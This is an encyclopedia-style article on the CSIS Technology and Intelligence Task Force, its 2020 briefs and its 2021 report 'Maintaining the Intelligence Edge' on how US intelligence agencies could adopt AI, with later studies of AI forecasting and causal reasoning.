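# The CSIS Technology and Intelligence Task Force and Its Report "Maintaining the Intelligence Edge"

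## How the task force was formed, who sat on it and who paid for it (2020)

The CSIS Technology and Intelligence Task Force was a group of former US officials and academics who studied how American intelligence agencies should use artificial intelligence and related technologies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan think tank in Washington, convened it in March 2020. The task force published three briefs that year: a framing brief (17 April), one on collecting intelligence (13 July) and one on analysing it (9 October). Its final report, *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge*, followed in January 2021 with 103 numbered recommendations, most of them addressed to the agencies.

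### The agencies and their earlier plan for AI

The US government's intelligence agencies are collectively called the intelligence community. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads it, with a principal deputy and a staff, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Lynch (2026), in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*, recounts that the office was created after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when an investigative commission found that the agencies had failed to connect what each of them knew. It now oversees 18 agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency. Most belong to other departments, mainly Defense, so the ODNI works largely by coordinating them through common policies, shared priorities and some influence over budgets. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction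 hours before Clayton vote*, reported that the office's acting head announced a 30% staff cut in July 2026, which has left it with fewer people for this work.

The largest agencies grew up around particular ways of getting information. The National Security Agency, which dates from 1952, collects signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Geospatial intelligence comes from imagery and mapping, and the government consolidated it in 1996 in what is now the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Human intelligence comes from people, typically foreigners recruited by CIA case officers, though the Defense Intelligence Agency also collects it for the military. *Intelligence Innovation* (2024), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another think tank, attributes this succession of new agencies to advances in technology that the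 older institutions could not absorb. Open-source intelligence, which comes from publicly or commercially available information, has no agency of its own. All-source analysts combine every kind of intelligence into assessments for policymakers.

Before the task force was formed, the ODNI had already released a strategy called Augmenting Intelligence using Machines, or AIM, on 16 January 2019, which C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI* (2019) covered at the time. Its chief sponsor was Sue Gordon, then principal deputy DNI, who wanted to solve the problem that data was growing exponentially while the number of people who could interpret it was not. ODNI's *The AIM Initiative* cites an estimate by Robert Cardillo, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom CSIS later recruited as a commissioner. He estimated that, at the accelerating pace of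 collection, his agency would need more than eight million imagery analysts by 2037 to process all its images. The figure extrapolates a trend and assumes that a person must look at every image, so it is better read as an argument for automation than as a forecast.

The ODNI set four investment objectives, ordered by time:

- **Immediately:** build the digital foundation, meaning shared data, labelling standards and computing power, and improve science and technology intelligence, which is intelligence about other countries' scientific and technical capabilities and plans.
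- **Short term:** adopt the best commercial and open-source "narrow" AI, that is, systems built for a single kind of task.
- **Medium term:** pay for AI assurance (ways of knowing that a system is reliable and hard to deceive) and for multimodal systems that can relate, say, intercepted audio to video.
- **Long term:** fund basic research on "sense-making", so that people and machines could work from a shared model of a situation.

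The ODNI gave three reasons for having one plan for the whole intelligence community when individual agencies already had AI projects. The agencies were bidding against one another for the same few machine-learning specialists, no agency could assemble the large, consistently labelled data sets that machine learning needs well on its own, and all the work depended on common computing infrastructure. The strategy also describes how these systems fail. A classifier trained on photographs taken from the ground may misread images taken from overhead, and very small changes to an image can cause it to misclassify the image.

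Work under AIM began before CSIS convened the task force. In August 2018, Gordon said that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was automating image processing, according to C4ISRNET. Federal Times' *Here's how a national intelligence watchdog is improving AI oversight* (2019) reported that by November 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general had begun compiling a list of existing and planned AI projects. This suggests that nobody outside the agencies yet had a full list. The ODNI also set about opening a hub for AIM in Washington and invited companies to take part, MeriTalk reported. The lasting result was a coordinating council. By April 2024, the ODNI's chief AI officer, John Beieler, led this council of his counterparts from all 18 agencies, according to Federal News Network. The council was drafting a directive on the use of AI and updating the ODNI's AI strategy, according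 to ExecutiveGov (2024).

### Members, staff and sponsors

CSIS (2020) announced the task force on 5 March 2020 and promised an "action plan" to guide government and industry in using technology to produce strategic intelligence, the national-level kind that goes to senior policymakers. It named as co-chairs Avril Haines, a former deputy national security adviser and deputy director of the CIA, and Stephanie O'Sullivan, Gordon's predecessor as principal deputy DNI. CSIS's list of members shows no other co-chair and does not include Stephen Hadley, George W. Bush's national security adviser.

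Twelve commissioners joined them. Five had run intelligence agencies or large parts of them:

- Robert Cardillo, former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency
- Rick Ledgett, former deputy director of the National Security Agency
- John McLaughlin, former deputy director and acting director of the CIA, by then teaching at Johns Hopkins
- Jami Miscik, former CIA deputy director for intelligence and chief executive of Kissinger Associates
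- Jason Matheny, former director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the community's research funding agency, and founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Three members came from defence. Marcel Lettre had been under secretary of defense for intelligence, Kari Bingen had been a deputy under secretary in the same field, and General Joseph Votel had commanded US Central Command and US Special Operations Command. John Carlin, a partner at the law firm Morrison & Foerster, had headed the Justice Department's national security work, and Michael Allen, a consultant, had been staff director of the House intelligence committee. The remaining two held university posts. Stephen Slick, a former CIA clandestine officer, directed the Intelligence Studies Project at the University of Texas at Austin, and Amy Zegart was a senior fellow at Stanford.

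Of the twelve, only Zegart is listed without a past government job. No one is listed with a post at a technology company, although CSIS gave only former offices for Bingen and Lettre. The panel knew the agencies from the inside but relied on others for much of its knowledge of the technology.

Two CSIS employees did the staff work. Kathleen Hicks, who directed the think tank's International Security Program, was senior adviser. Brian Katz, a fellow in that programme, was research director and wrote all three briefs.

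Four companies that did business with the government paid for the project. Booz Allen Hamilton is a large consulting and technology contractor. Rebellion Defense was a young company selling AI software to the military. Redhorse Corporation sells data analysis and technology services to federal agencies. Thomson Reuters Special Services, a subsidiary of the information company, sells data and investigative research to government clients. Each stood to gain if the agencies bought more from outside. CSIS called them "initial sponsors" at the launch, but the final report thanks the same four. CSIS did not give the amounts in the press release or on the task force's page.

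Haines stepped down as co-chair and left the task force at the end of July 2020, after the brief on collection and before the brief on analysis and the final report. O'Sullivan was then the only co-chair. *ISP Participates in Task Force on Technology and Intelligence* (2021), a notice of 15 January from the Intelligence Studies Project, which Slick directed at the University of Texas, still described Haines, by then the nominee for DNI, as a chair. Hicks and Katz both left in January 2021, the month the final report appeared. CSIS's *Online Event* (2021) lists ten of the twelve commissioners, all but Ledgett and Zegart, on the programme for the online presentation of the report on 14 January.

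### How the task force worked and what it left out

CSIS justified the project by noting that many scholars had written about how new technology would affect warfare, but few had written about how it would affect intelligence, at least in unclassified work. The research plan had three modules of three months each, on collection, analysis and distribution (how finished intelligence reaches the people who use it). CSIS published a brief on collection and another on analysis, but put its findings on distribution directly into the final report.

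For each module, Katz's team first reviewed strategy documents from the ODNI and the Pentagon, think-tank reports, and academic and business writing on AI in analytic work. Over the year the task force also held dozens of interviews and "deep-dive" briefings with officials, congressional staff, researchers and companies. Each module then had one formal meeting, where the commissioners, outside technologists and some serving officials heard and responded to the initial findings.

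More than a dozen technology firms briefed the task force, and the final report names eight of them: Anduril, Amazon Web Services, CalypsoAI, Ginkgo Bioworks, Google, Microsoft, Palantir and Primer AI. The ODNI advised the task force throughout the year. In its acknowledgments, the task force also thanked people at the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and staff of both congressional intelligence committees. It did not thank the National Security Agency there, though the agency's former deputy director sat on the panel.

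This method suits questions such as why a purchase takes years or why analysts distrust a tool, which former agency heads and serving officials can answer from experience. It is less suited to judging how well a given product would perform on intelligence data, because the task force relied on vendors' briefings and published work for this, and its research plan included no trials.

The task force deliberately limited its scope. It concentrated on AI and machine learning, cloud computing, advanced sensors and data analytics, because the agencies could apply these soon and because each depends on the others. It covered quantum systems, robotics, synthetic biology, 5G networks and satellites only briefly. It also gave little attention to two of the agencies' missions, covert action (secret operations meant to influence events abroad) and counterintelligence (defence against foreign spies).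 It considered intelligence for military operations only where it fed into assessments for national leaders.

### The framing brief of April 2020

Katz set out the task force's starting assumptions in CSIS's *The Intelligence Edge*, six weeks after the launch. He thought four converging trends could help the agencies at each stage of their work: more sensors, more data, better algorithms and cheaper computing power. Software could sort satellite images, transcribe intercepted speech, sift reports for analysts, check analysts' judgments against the data, and tailor what each policymaker received. For analysts, he most stressed the time they could gain, which he called "strategic bandwidth." If machines handled routine summaries, analysts could think about what events meant.

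China and Russia would also benefit from the same tools. Cameras, biometrics and AI surveillance would make it harder for case officers to meet sources unseen. Hostile services might slip false records into the data used to train American systems, or flood analysts with convincing fakes. Katz argued that both rivals had a structural advantage because their governments could steer civilian technology companies towards military and intelligence work. He based this on Chinese military writing about "intelligentized" warfare and on a remark about China's political culture by Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor and writer. He described no operation in which either country had used such tools, so his claim in this brief is an inference from how the two states are organised.

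The agencies' own habits were also an obstacle. They took years to buy technology that companies replaced within months. They kept their data in separate systems and labeled it differently. Their analysts also could not responsibly rely on a conclusion if nobody could explain the reasoning behind it.

Katz asked what the agencies are for. If companies can sell good satellite pictures, some signals data and competent analysis of world events at a fraction of the cost, whole intelligence organisations might become redundant. He proposed, as a working hypothesis, that the agencies should focus their technology on stealing secrets and explaining them with context and foresight, which outsiders cannot match. He also warned that new entities and other "org chart" solutions would not by themselves get technology into the hands of working officers.

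## The 2020 briefs on collecting and analysing intelligence with AI

Katz began with collection in *The Collection Edge*, which CSIS published on 13 July 2020. He asked how new technology could help geospatial, signals and human intelligence, and how it could help adversaries. The agencies faced changing targets as well as the surplus of data that had prompted the AIM strategy. Their targets already included rival great powers, terrorism, cyberattacks and disinformation, and Covid-19 had added global health that spring.

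### Uses of AI in collection

Satellites and other advanced sensors are scarce, so someone has to schedule what each one observes. Katz proposed that software do much of this scheduling. It would forecast requests, pick the best sensor for each and learn from how analysts had assigned sensors before. National priorities would still be set centrally, but decisions about particular targets and sensors would be made at lower levels.

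Software could also learn what normal activity looks like at a site such as a naval base and alert an analyst when something unusual happened. An alert could then automatically direct another sensor to the site.

The agencies already used AI to label satellite images and aerial video, and to transcribe and translate intercepted speech. Katz expected these tools to become more precise. Image recognition software might identify a tank's make, model and origin instead of just labelling it a tank, and language software might summarise a conversation or detect the speaker's emotions. Sorting programs would scan everything collected and send each analyst only what they had asked for.

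"Edge" devices could process some data where it was collected. An officer in a hostile area could send back results in close to real time. Troops who captured a phone could extract names, numbers and pictures of particular people, and units in the field would need national satellites less often. For human intelligence, Katz suggested that software could search public data for people worth recruiting and help check that recruits had access to the information they offered. He described the image and speech processing as existing practice and most of the rest as possible in the coming years.

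### Four threats and the case for adaptability

Katz expected rivals, especially China and Russia, to use the same technology against American intelligence collection in four ways, which he called detection, denial, disruption and deception.

Detection mainly threatens human intelligence. Katz now expected the surveillance he had described in the framing brief to spread to neutral and allied countries. A foreign service can also combine hacked records with the traces people leave online to identify officers at home. Denial means shutting collectors out. Better encryption and constant surveillance of American officers leave less to collect, no matter how well software schedules the sensors.

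Disruption means attacking the collection systems themselves. For instance, poisoned training data could make an image classifier mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one. Deception leaves the systems running but floods them with fake images, conversations and reports. One participant in the task force's discussions predicted a "vanishingly short shelf-life of secrets."

As in the framing brief, Katz named no operation in which either country had done these things. His argument about disruption is the best supported, because image classifiers have known weaknesses, which the ODNI had already described in its strategy.

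The agencies also had problems of their own making. Slow contracting made it hard to retrain a model when the target changed. Commercial training data often came from anonymous workers around the world, and vendors disclosed little about their models, so an agency could not be sure that the data was sound. Some agencies were considering giving companies unclassified government data to train on instead, but Katz was unsure that this would produce new insights. Data scientists often had second-tier roles in teams built around older specialities.

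He concluded that adaptability in where, how and what the agencies collect might be the organising principle for the years ahead. The United States no longer dominated the market for these technologies and could not assume that its leading companies would help. Priorities could also change faster than agencies could buy new systems, as the pandemic had just shown. A model trained to recognise tanks does not help to track an epidemic, but an agency that can retrain its models quickly, buy commercial imagery or draw on an ally's collection can at least adapt. The advice is sensible but loose, since it gives a buyer little help in choosing between two systems beyond favouring the one that is easier to change. The task force left specific recommendations to its final report.

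### One question, step by step

Katz then turned to analysts in CSIS's *The Analytic Edge*, published on 9 October 2020. He described an all-source analyst who worked from several unconnected message queues, shared drives and hand-kept spreadsheets. One of his sample questions was "what is adversary X's strategy for Y?", which is hard to answer because a single report rarely contains the answer. If Y were a neighbouring country, the process he proposed would run roughly as follows.

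1. Software ranks the day's intercepts, agent reports, diplomatic cables and social media posts, and recommends others, much as a shopping site recommends products. The analyst tells it which subjects and warning signs matter, and it learns from what the analyst chooses to read.
2. Language software summarises the reports and tags each with its time, place, people and events. The analyst decides which ones to read in full.
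3. Another tool files the extracted facts in a "knowledge base", a structured store that updates itself as reports arrive. The analyst designs the categories, which here might include X's officials, its companies in Y and its military units near the border.
4. Algorithms search for patterns, such as the same few officials appearing behind both loans and troop movements, and for departures from X's usual behaviour. The analyst and a data scientist first decide which words and events count as signs of "strategy". The analyst then judges whether a pattern means anything.
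5. Once the analyst has a provisional answer, software looks for reports that contradict it and suggests other explanations. The analyst weighs these, decides how confident to be and writes the assessment.

Katz saw the last step as a remedy for analysts' tendency to trust a few secret sources and discount everything else. The step works only if the software goes back to the original reports, because a report that ranked low at the start may never have reached the knowledge base.

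He also wanted software to take over some of the analysts' work. Many daily updates on conflict zones summarised news reports, and a program could draft these updates for an analyst to correct. He suggested that open-source tools might "supplement or even substitute for" analysts in long-range political and economic forecasting, where the agencies' record was mixed.

### The limits Katz saw

The most practical limit was labelling, because machine learning needed large quantities of labelled examples. A company can pay crowds of strangers to produce them, but secret material can only be labelled by people with security clearances, who did it mostly by hand. Katz thought this would become untenable as the amount of data grew.

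Analytic reasoning was also hard to model. Analysts combine formal methods with intuition and knowledge of a culture that they have built up over years, and software cannot take over a task that nobody can define precisely. Analysts' choices also introduce bias. In the example above, an analyst who assumes that X's strategy is military will search for military terms and find military activity.

Katz also returned to unexplained results, which he now judged "untrustworthy and unusable." Rivals could achieve the same effect as faking or poisoning data merely by convincing analysts that their tools were compromised.

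Katz thought the greatest barrier might be the analysts. They trusted secret reporting and established methods, doubted open sources and had seen many tools that did not suit their work. Their managers often stayed in post for only two or three years, so they had little reason to back a long project that might fail. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, raised the opposite worry, that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. Katz was writing about tools that produced rankings and charts, which are easier to distrust than a well-argued page of prose.

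### "What" and "why"

Katz divided a policymaker's question into five parts: what is happening, why, what its impact is, where it is heading and what it implies for the United States. He argued that technology was immediately useful for the "what" and could help measure impact. It was less capable on the "why", meaning the drivers, intentions and motives of foreign actors. As AI improved, it might learn to identify those drivers and so help predict where events were heading. Explaining the implications would "remain the unique strength of the human analyst."

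This division mattered a lot to the agencies because Katz still expected private companies to match them on the "what". He wrote before there were capable language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have since tested these models on parts of the claim.

#### Forecasting the outlook

AI has advanced most on the outlook. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. Its questions come from data series such as share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In an earlier update, Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters led by 0.017 points on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome. The institute projected that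 AI would draw level in November 2026. By July, earlier than projected, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Comparing the best of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, far too high to be evidence of a difference.

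Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objected in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, although teams that discuss and update their forecasts do better. It also suspected that AI systems were copying the market prices they were shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gave this suspicion some support. None of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten the price supplied with the question. The superforecasters had not reliably beaten it either, so the finding is more a reason to doubt the market questions as a test than to doubt AI in particular.

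Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by recruiting ten professionals for each tournament and hiding their answers from the AI systems, or "bots". *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analysed the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions and the professionals answered 99 of them. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals had not answered, and compared their combined forecast with that of the professionals. The bots scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. A year earlier they had been 20.03 points behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a gap of 0.26 points in the summer tournament, which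 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

AI forecasts about as well as very good human forecasters on short-term questions with clear answers. Katz was right to single out forecasting as work that analysts might hand over, but he expected machines to learn what drives events before they could predict them. The forecasting results came without comparable evidence that AI understands motives.

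When policymakers ask about implications, however, they usually want to know what will happen if the government does one thing and not another. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, though he considers AI at least as good as the best humans on ordinary questions. Katz's claim about implications is therefore still largely untested.

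#### Explaining causes and motives

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, came closer to the "why". They tested five models on 42 questions about the war that broke out in the Middle East in late February 2026, after the models' training had ended. At each of 11 moments, the models received only news published up to that point and gave probabilities for events such as an Iranian attack on shipping. The score was one minus the average error, so a model that always answered 50% would get 0.5.

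The models averaged 0.72 overall. They scored 0.79 on economic effects but 0.67 on both escalation to new countries and political signalling. The day before the first strikes, GPT-5.4 gave weight to reports of progress in the talks and treated the American military build-up mainly as leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned that a deployment of that size had created its own pressure to attack. The gap between economics and politics fits Katz's distinction, but it rests on few questions about one war, and Li and colleagues did not ask human analysts the same questions.

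Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested explanation more directly in *SemEval-2026 Task 12*. They wrote 2,831 multiple-choice questions about real news events and asked AI systems to find each event's direct cause in a set of about 20 documents, some of them irrelevant. A system earned a full point for choosing exactly the right causes, half a point for choosing only some of them, and nothing if it included a wrong one. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored about 69% on a trial of 200 questions. The winning entry in the competition scored 0.95.

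This is a narrow kind of "why". In one example, videos of an assassination circulated because a man had fired at Shinzo Abe, the former Japanese prime minister, but the man's motive does not come up. Even so, the three people who checked the causal links agreed only moderately, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. How Cao and colleagues built the test also bears on Katz's worry about labelling. Language models extracted the events and arranged them into timelines, which is much of the work of filling a knowledge base. People checked the results, and human labellers were still needed to judge which events caused others.

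At the start of 2026, models did worse at inferring what others think. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, asked models to work out what characters in stories knew and what they would do next. Most scored close to chance and well below people. Stronger models have come out since, and short stories are very different from foreign governments, but an analyst who asks about X's strategy needs the same kind of inference about what X's leaders believe.

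The test closest to an analyst's daily work is *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), from cybersecurity. Its tasks come from the routine of a large company's threat researchers, who sort incoming articles, search further and draft a report. According to the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), the models, which included some of GPT-4's class, sorted 488 articles adequately, but their work got worse at each later stage. None drafted reports that analysts would accept on complex cases of attribution, which means identifying who was behind an attack. For models of that generation, the pattern is close to what Katz described.

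His distinction has therefore held in part. AI can now often identify the event that triggered another, but the evidence on whether it can infer intentions is thinner and less favourable. All of these tests use public or invented material, however, and Katz noted that an intercept or a human source may be the only way to discover a government's plans. An analyst who has read the intercept will explain X's strategy better than a model that has read only the newspapers, even if the model reasons better.

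## The final report of January 2021: findings and recommendations

The CSIS task force's final report had three main findings. The intelligence agencies could already use existing technology in many ways and did not need to wait for better tools. Their main obstacle was their own culture, which the task force called resistant to change, attached to traditional methods and, despite the agencies' public image, averse to risk. If they failed to adapt, they would lose ground to China and Russia, and policymakers would turn to private organisations that could supply comparable intelligence faster and more cheaply.

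The findings about rivals and the uses of technology largely repeat what Katz had written in the 2020 briefs. On culture, Katz had suspected that analysts were the greatest barrier to AI in analysis, but the task force blamed the habits of the whole intelligence community. Most of its recommendations follow from this finding.

### Is culture the main obstacle?

The task force heard several times that the agencies had a culture problem, not a technology problem, and its case rests mostly on such interviews. The only figures on delay came from two software companies. One reported 10 months between the award of a contract and being on contract, and the other reported 2.5 years between the agency's requirements and the first delivery. The task force did not say whether these cases were typical, and both companies stood to gain from faster buying. It also judged the agencies "flatly behind the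 technology curve" without measuring the gap. It did not count the AI tools in use, compare the agencies with a company or a foreign service, or estimate how much harm the delays had done.

Other investigators heard similar complaints. The House intelligence committee's Subcommittee on Strategic Technologies and Advanced Research blamed secrecy, rules and "a culture that often punishes risk" in *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile* (2020), which the task force cited. For *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022), the National Academies, which advise the government on science, interviewed the agencies' own science and technology managers, who described research contracts as slow, complicated and inflexible. The National Academies' committee had read CSIS's report and agreed with many of its recommendations, so its findings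 were not fully independent, but the interviews add the buyers' view to that of the sellers.

The National Academies also described obstacles that bolder managers could not remove. Some of the apparent reluctance to change comes from the need to keep secrets. Security rules limit contact with foreign researchers, although most research teams in American universities and companies include some. Much new office equipment has built-in Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, which are a hazard in a secure building and hard to take out.

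*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) examines two forecasting tools that the agencies paid to develop and then barely used. One was a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract priced at 60% of its payout implies a 60% chance. The intelligence community opened it on its classified network in 2010, using points instead of money. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it, but one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the results. The other tool, from a 2010–2015 research programme, was an algorithm that combined people's direct estimates of probability and gave more weight to the best forecasters. None of the 25 officials interviewed for the study knew of any attempt to use its output in finished reports.

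Samotin and colleagues asked these officials how such tools could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacle they implied. Bureaucratic politics, such as a lack of career rewards for using the tools, came up in 60% of the interviews, a lack of interest in numerical probabilities in 56%, and ignorance of the forecasts' accuracy in 48%. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use or the lack of visible reasoning behind the forecasts, a flaw that Katz had thought would make a tool unusable.

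This supports the task force's emphasis on culture, since workable tools failed for human reasons. But "culture" here covers several problems that need different remedies. Training can correct ignorance, but it will not change what earns an analyst a promotion. Policymakers also contributed to the failure, because some had little use for probabilities. The sample was small, and Samotin and colleagues found many interviewees through forecasting projects, so the interviewees may have viewed the tools more favorably than their coworkers did.

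Favere (2024), a CIA officer with 15 years in open-source work, disputes the diagnosis more directly in *Debating Open Source*. She argues that senior leaders have not acted on open-source intelligence because nobody has told them clearly enough what the agencies need it for, and she calls their hesitation "a healthy symptom of a functioning system." The task force came close to this view when it conceded that analysts might reasonably ignore tools that brought them no clear gain.

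Culture is therefore a well-documented obstacle, but the task force did not show that it is the main one. To do so, it would have had to compare the effects of culture with those of security rules, budgets and inadequate tools.

### How the task force arranged its recommendations

The task force grouped its recommendations into uses of technology and six "enablers", its word for the conditions that adoption depends on. The enablers, shown in the last six rows below, account for 76 of the 103 recommendations.

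| Area | Numbers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 1–8 | Sensors that sort data at the point of collection (8) |
| Analysis | 9–15 | Training analysts to explain AI to policymakers (15) |
| Distribution | 16–24 | A live video channel for senior analysts (20) |
| Open-source intelligence | 25–27 | Unclassified offices near technology hubs (27) |
| Workforce and culture | 28–43 | Extra pay for staff who use technical skills (33) |
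| Acquisition and adoption | 44–57 | Giving users early prototypes to try (56) |
| Partnerships | 58–78 | A shared cloud with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand (72) |
| Research and development | 79–86 | Protected money for basic research (84) |
| Infrastructure and security | 87–99 | Common standards for labelling data (90) |
| Ethics and governance | 100–103 | Guidance on bias in AI (103) |

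The recommendations include new institutions and many requests for a review, a pilot or a working group. The task force did not estimate the cost of any recommendation and set a target date for only one. To help the incoming DNI choose among them, it identified eight priorities, including the innovation initiative, the investment fund and better use of open sources.

### Leadership, money and posts

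The DNI would start by launching an Intelligence Innovation Initiative (44), which could include many of the other proposals. The principal deputy DNI would run it and treat innovation as the most important part of the job (45). The deputy would also write a framework for weighing the risk of a failed purchase against the risk of buying nothing (47). The task force thought officials considered only the first risk, and this framework is its most direct response to the culture it had criticised.

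An Intelligence Innovation Board (58) would bring technology companies, researchers and venture capitalists together with the agencies every quarter. The ODNI's director of science and technology, a post the National Academies described as "more coordinator than leader," would become chief technology officer for the whole intelligence community (79). A Technology Investment Fund (80) would give the ODNI money to spend over several years. The task force expected the agencies to follow private companies in most areas, but wanted the fund to pay for tools that only intelligence agencies need and for longer-term work in fields such as biotechnology and quantum computing.

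The task force proposed many new entities despite Katz's earlier warning about "org chart" solutions. It would defend them by arguing that a senior official with a budget can overrule a cautious procurement office and that a working officer cannot.

In Recommendation 4, the only one with a date, the task force proposed that the collection agencies, especially the CIA and the National Security Agency, aim to double by 2023 the number of posts devoted to collecting intelligence on foreign emerging technologies. The task force gave no starting number, so an outsider could not check whether the agencies had met the target. Recommendation 5 would give foreign emerging technologies a higher rank in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which guides what the agencies collect, and Recommendation 12 would make them a core subject for analysts, alongside politics and military affairs.

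### Commercial AI, a test cell and forecasting

For analysts, the task force started with routine work. It urged the agencies to buy commercial AI quickly to sort, summarise and categorise incoming reports (9), while watching for security risks and poor performance. It also proposed that the CIA's analysts set up a small "red cell" with data scientists and the latest AI tools to show what AI could do with open sources (10). The task force suggested foreign disinformation as a first subject and thought that a visible success would persuade more colleagues than any paper or speech. Because it also advised choosing a problem that suited AI, a success would show what the tools could do in a favourable case, not how they would perform across the agency.

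Under Recommendation 13, the National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence community's joint assessments, would add the prediction market's forecasts to most of the key judgments in those assessments. It would also send the White House's National Security Council quarterly updates based on the market. The task force assumed "the continued successful operation" of the market, but according to Samotin and colleagues, the market's funding had expired in 2020.

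The task force also claimed that the prediction market had beaten traditional analysis in direct comparisons. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) made such a comparison using 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports. Because the reports expressed likelihood in words, experienced analysts read them and supplied the percentages, so the comparison tested these readers as well as the reports. The readers' own forecasts, made individually, were about as accurate as the market's. The result is a reason to keep testing prediction markets, but it does not show that pooling many people's opinions explains the market's advantage over the reports.

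Recommendation 14 was better designed. It proposed that the agencies hold forecasting tournaments between people, AI models and combinations of the two, with one team using only open sources. If that team did as well on some questions as teams with access to secrets, the agencies would learn that those questions do not need expensive collection. The tournaments would also have provided the kind of measurement that the task force lacked.

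### Where open-source intelligence should sit

The task force proposed that an agency answering a policymaker's question first search what the agencies already hold and what is publicly available, and save secret collection for the gaps, such as a hostile government's plans. Agencies tend to turn straight to their own satellites, intercepts or agents. The proposed order would cost less and put fewer agents at risk, but it would make open-source intelligence the starting point for almost every question.

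At the time, the government's main open-source organisation was a centre within one directorate of the CIA. None of the commissioners thought that was the right place for it. They considered three alternatives:

- **A new, independent agency.** It could stay close to the agencies' daily work while also serving outside customers, testing new tools and addressing the public. But the government would have to build it almost from scratch, and it might still struggle in a community that prefers secrets.
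- **The State Department.** Diplomats already rely on unclassified information, and the centre could deal more easily with companies and researchers. But the agencies might neglect open sources if the experts worked outside their daily routine.
- **The ODNI.** A centre there could serve every agency without belonging to any one of them. But the ODNI exists to coordinate, not to run a large collection and analysis operation.

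The task force's members could not agree, so they asked the ODNI and Congress to commission a study (25) and, in the meantime, to appoint one person to lead open-source work across the agencies (26).

At least one commissioner, Zegart, already favored a separate agency for open-source intelligence before the final report. According to Favere, she and Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, wrote in 2019 that keeping open-source work in the CIA was like "keeping the air force within the army." Zegart (2023) still argued for a separate agency two years after the task force finished.

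Favere complains that few of the prominent reformers have done the work themselves. Practitioners argue about how much they should process data before passing it on, and whether the craft should focus on data analysis or on knowledge of languages, media and history. Moving the centre to another department would settle neither question. She also describes paying private organisations to do most of the work, an option not among the task force's three. Supporters of this option argue that companies adapt faster and can use some commercial data that the agencies legally cannot.

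### Personalised intelligence and its risks

Only the final report covers the third phase of research, on distribution. The idea was to deliver intelligence roughly as online services deliver news. Software would use a policymaker's responsibilities, calendar and reading habits to help an analyst assemble a personal folder for each morning. It could suggest articles that people in similar jobs were reading and send urgent alerts based on a person's rank, role and location. It would also record how readers used each product, so that analysts knew what was useful.

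The task force warned that too much personalization could harm policymakers. An official who favours a certain policy will tend to open reports that support it, and software that learns from those choices will supply more such reports. The agencies have a duty to tell policymakers what they need to know, even when it is unwelcome. The task force therefore wanted analysts to keep control of what each reader received, and it suggested that the software also offer products with differing judgments. But none of its nine recommendations on distribution requires this. The closest is to study what data such a system would need and how to protect readers' confidentiality (16).

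Senior officials might also not want software to monitor their reading, particularly if they barely knew the analysts who served them. The agencies have fewer customers than a shopping site, and one former ODNI official doubted that there were enough to train a model on. These problems make the full version of the idea unlikely to work soon, which also reduces the danger of bias.

Recommendation 23 goes further and calls for testing whether AI could instantly decide who needs to see a document. Security staff often made these decisions with little sense of how urgently someone needed the information. A mistake here could expose a source, which is worse than a badly chosen article.

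### Reliability, explanation and privacy

The task force called for testing as well as speed. AI systems have the weaknesses that the ODNI had described, and their performance can drift after they enter service. The task force wanted the agencies to adopt common methods of testing and validation (98) and to keep monitoring systems in use. A National AI/ML Red-Teaming Center (97), set up with the Pentagon, would attack the government's own systems as a foreign intelligence service might, to find their weaknesses before an adversary did. For this proposal, the task force cited an October 2020 paper that Haines had co-written for the consultancy WestExec Advisors after she left the task force.

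The agencies would also agree on standards for explaining AI (101), covering where analysts should not use certain algorithms and how they should describe AI's part in a finished assessment. Until users had validated a model, the task force wanted data scientists and analysts to stay "in the loop", especially where the results fed into important decisions. The rule is sound, but it appears in the discussion rather than in the numbered recommendations, and the task force did not specify who would declare a model validated.

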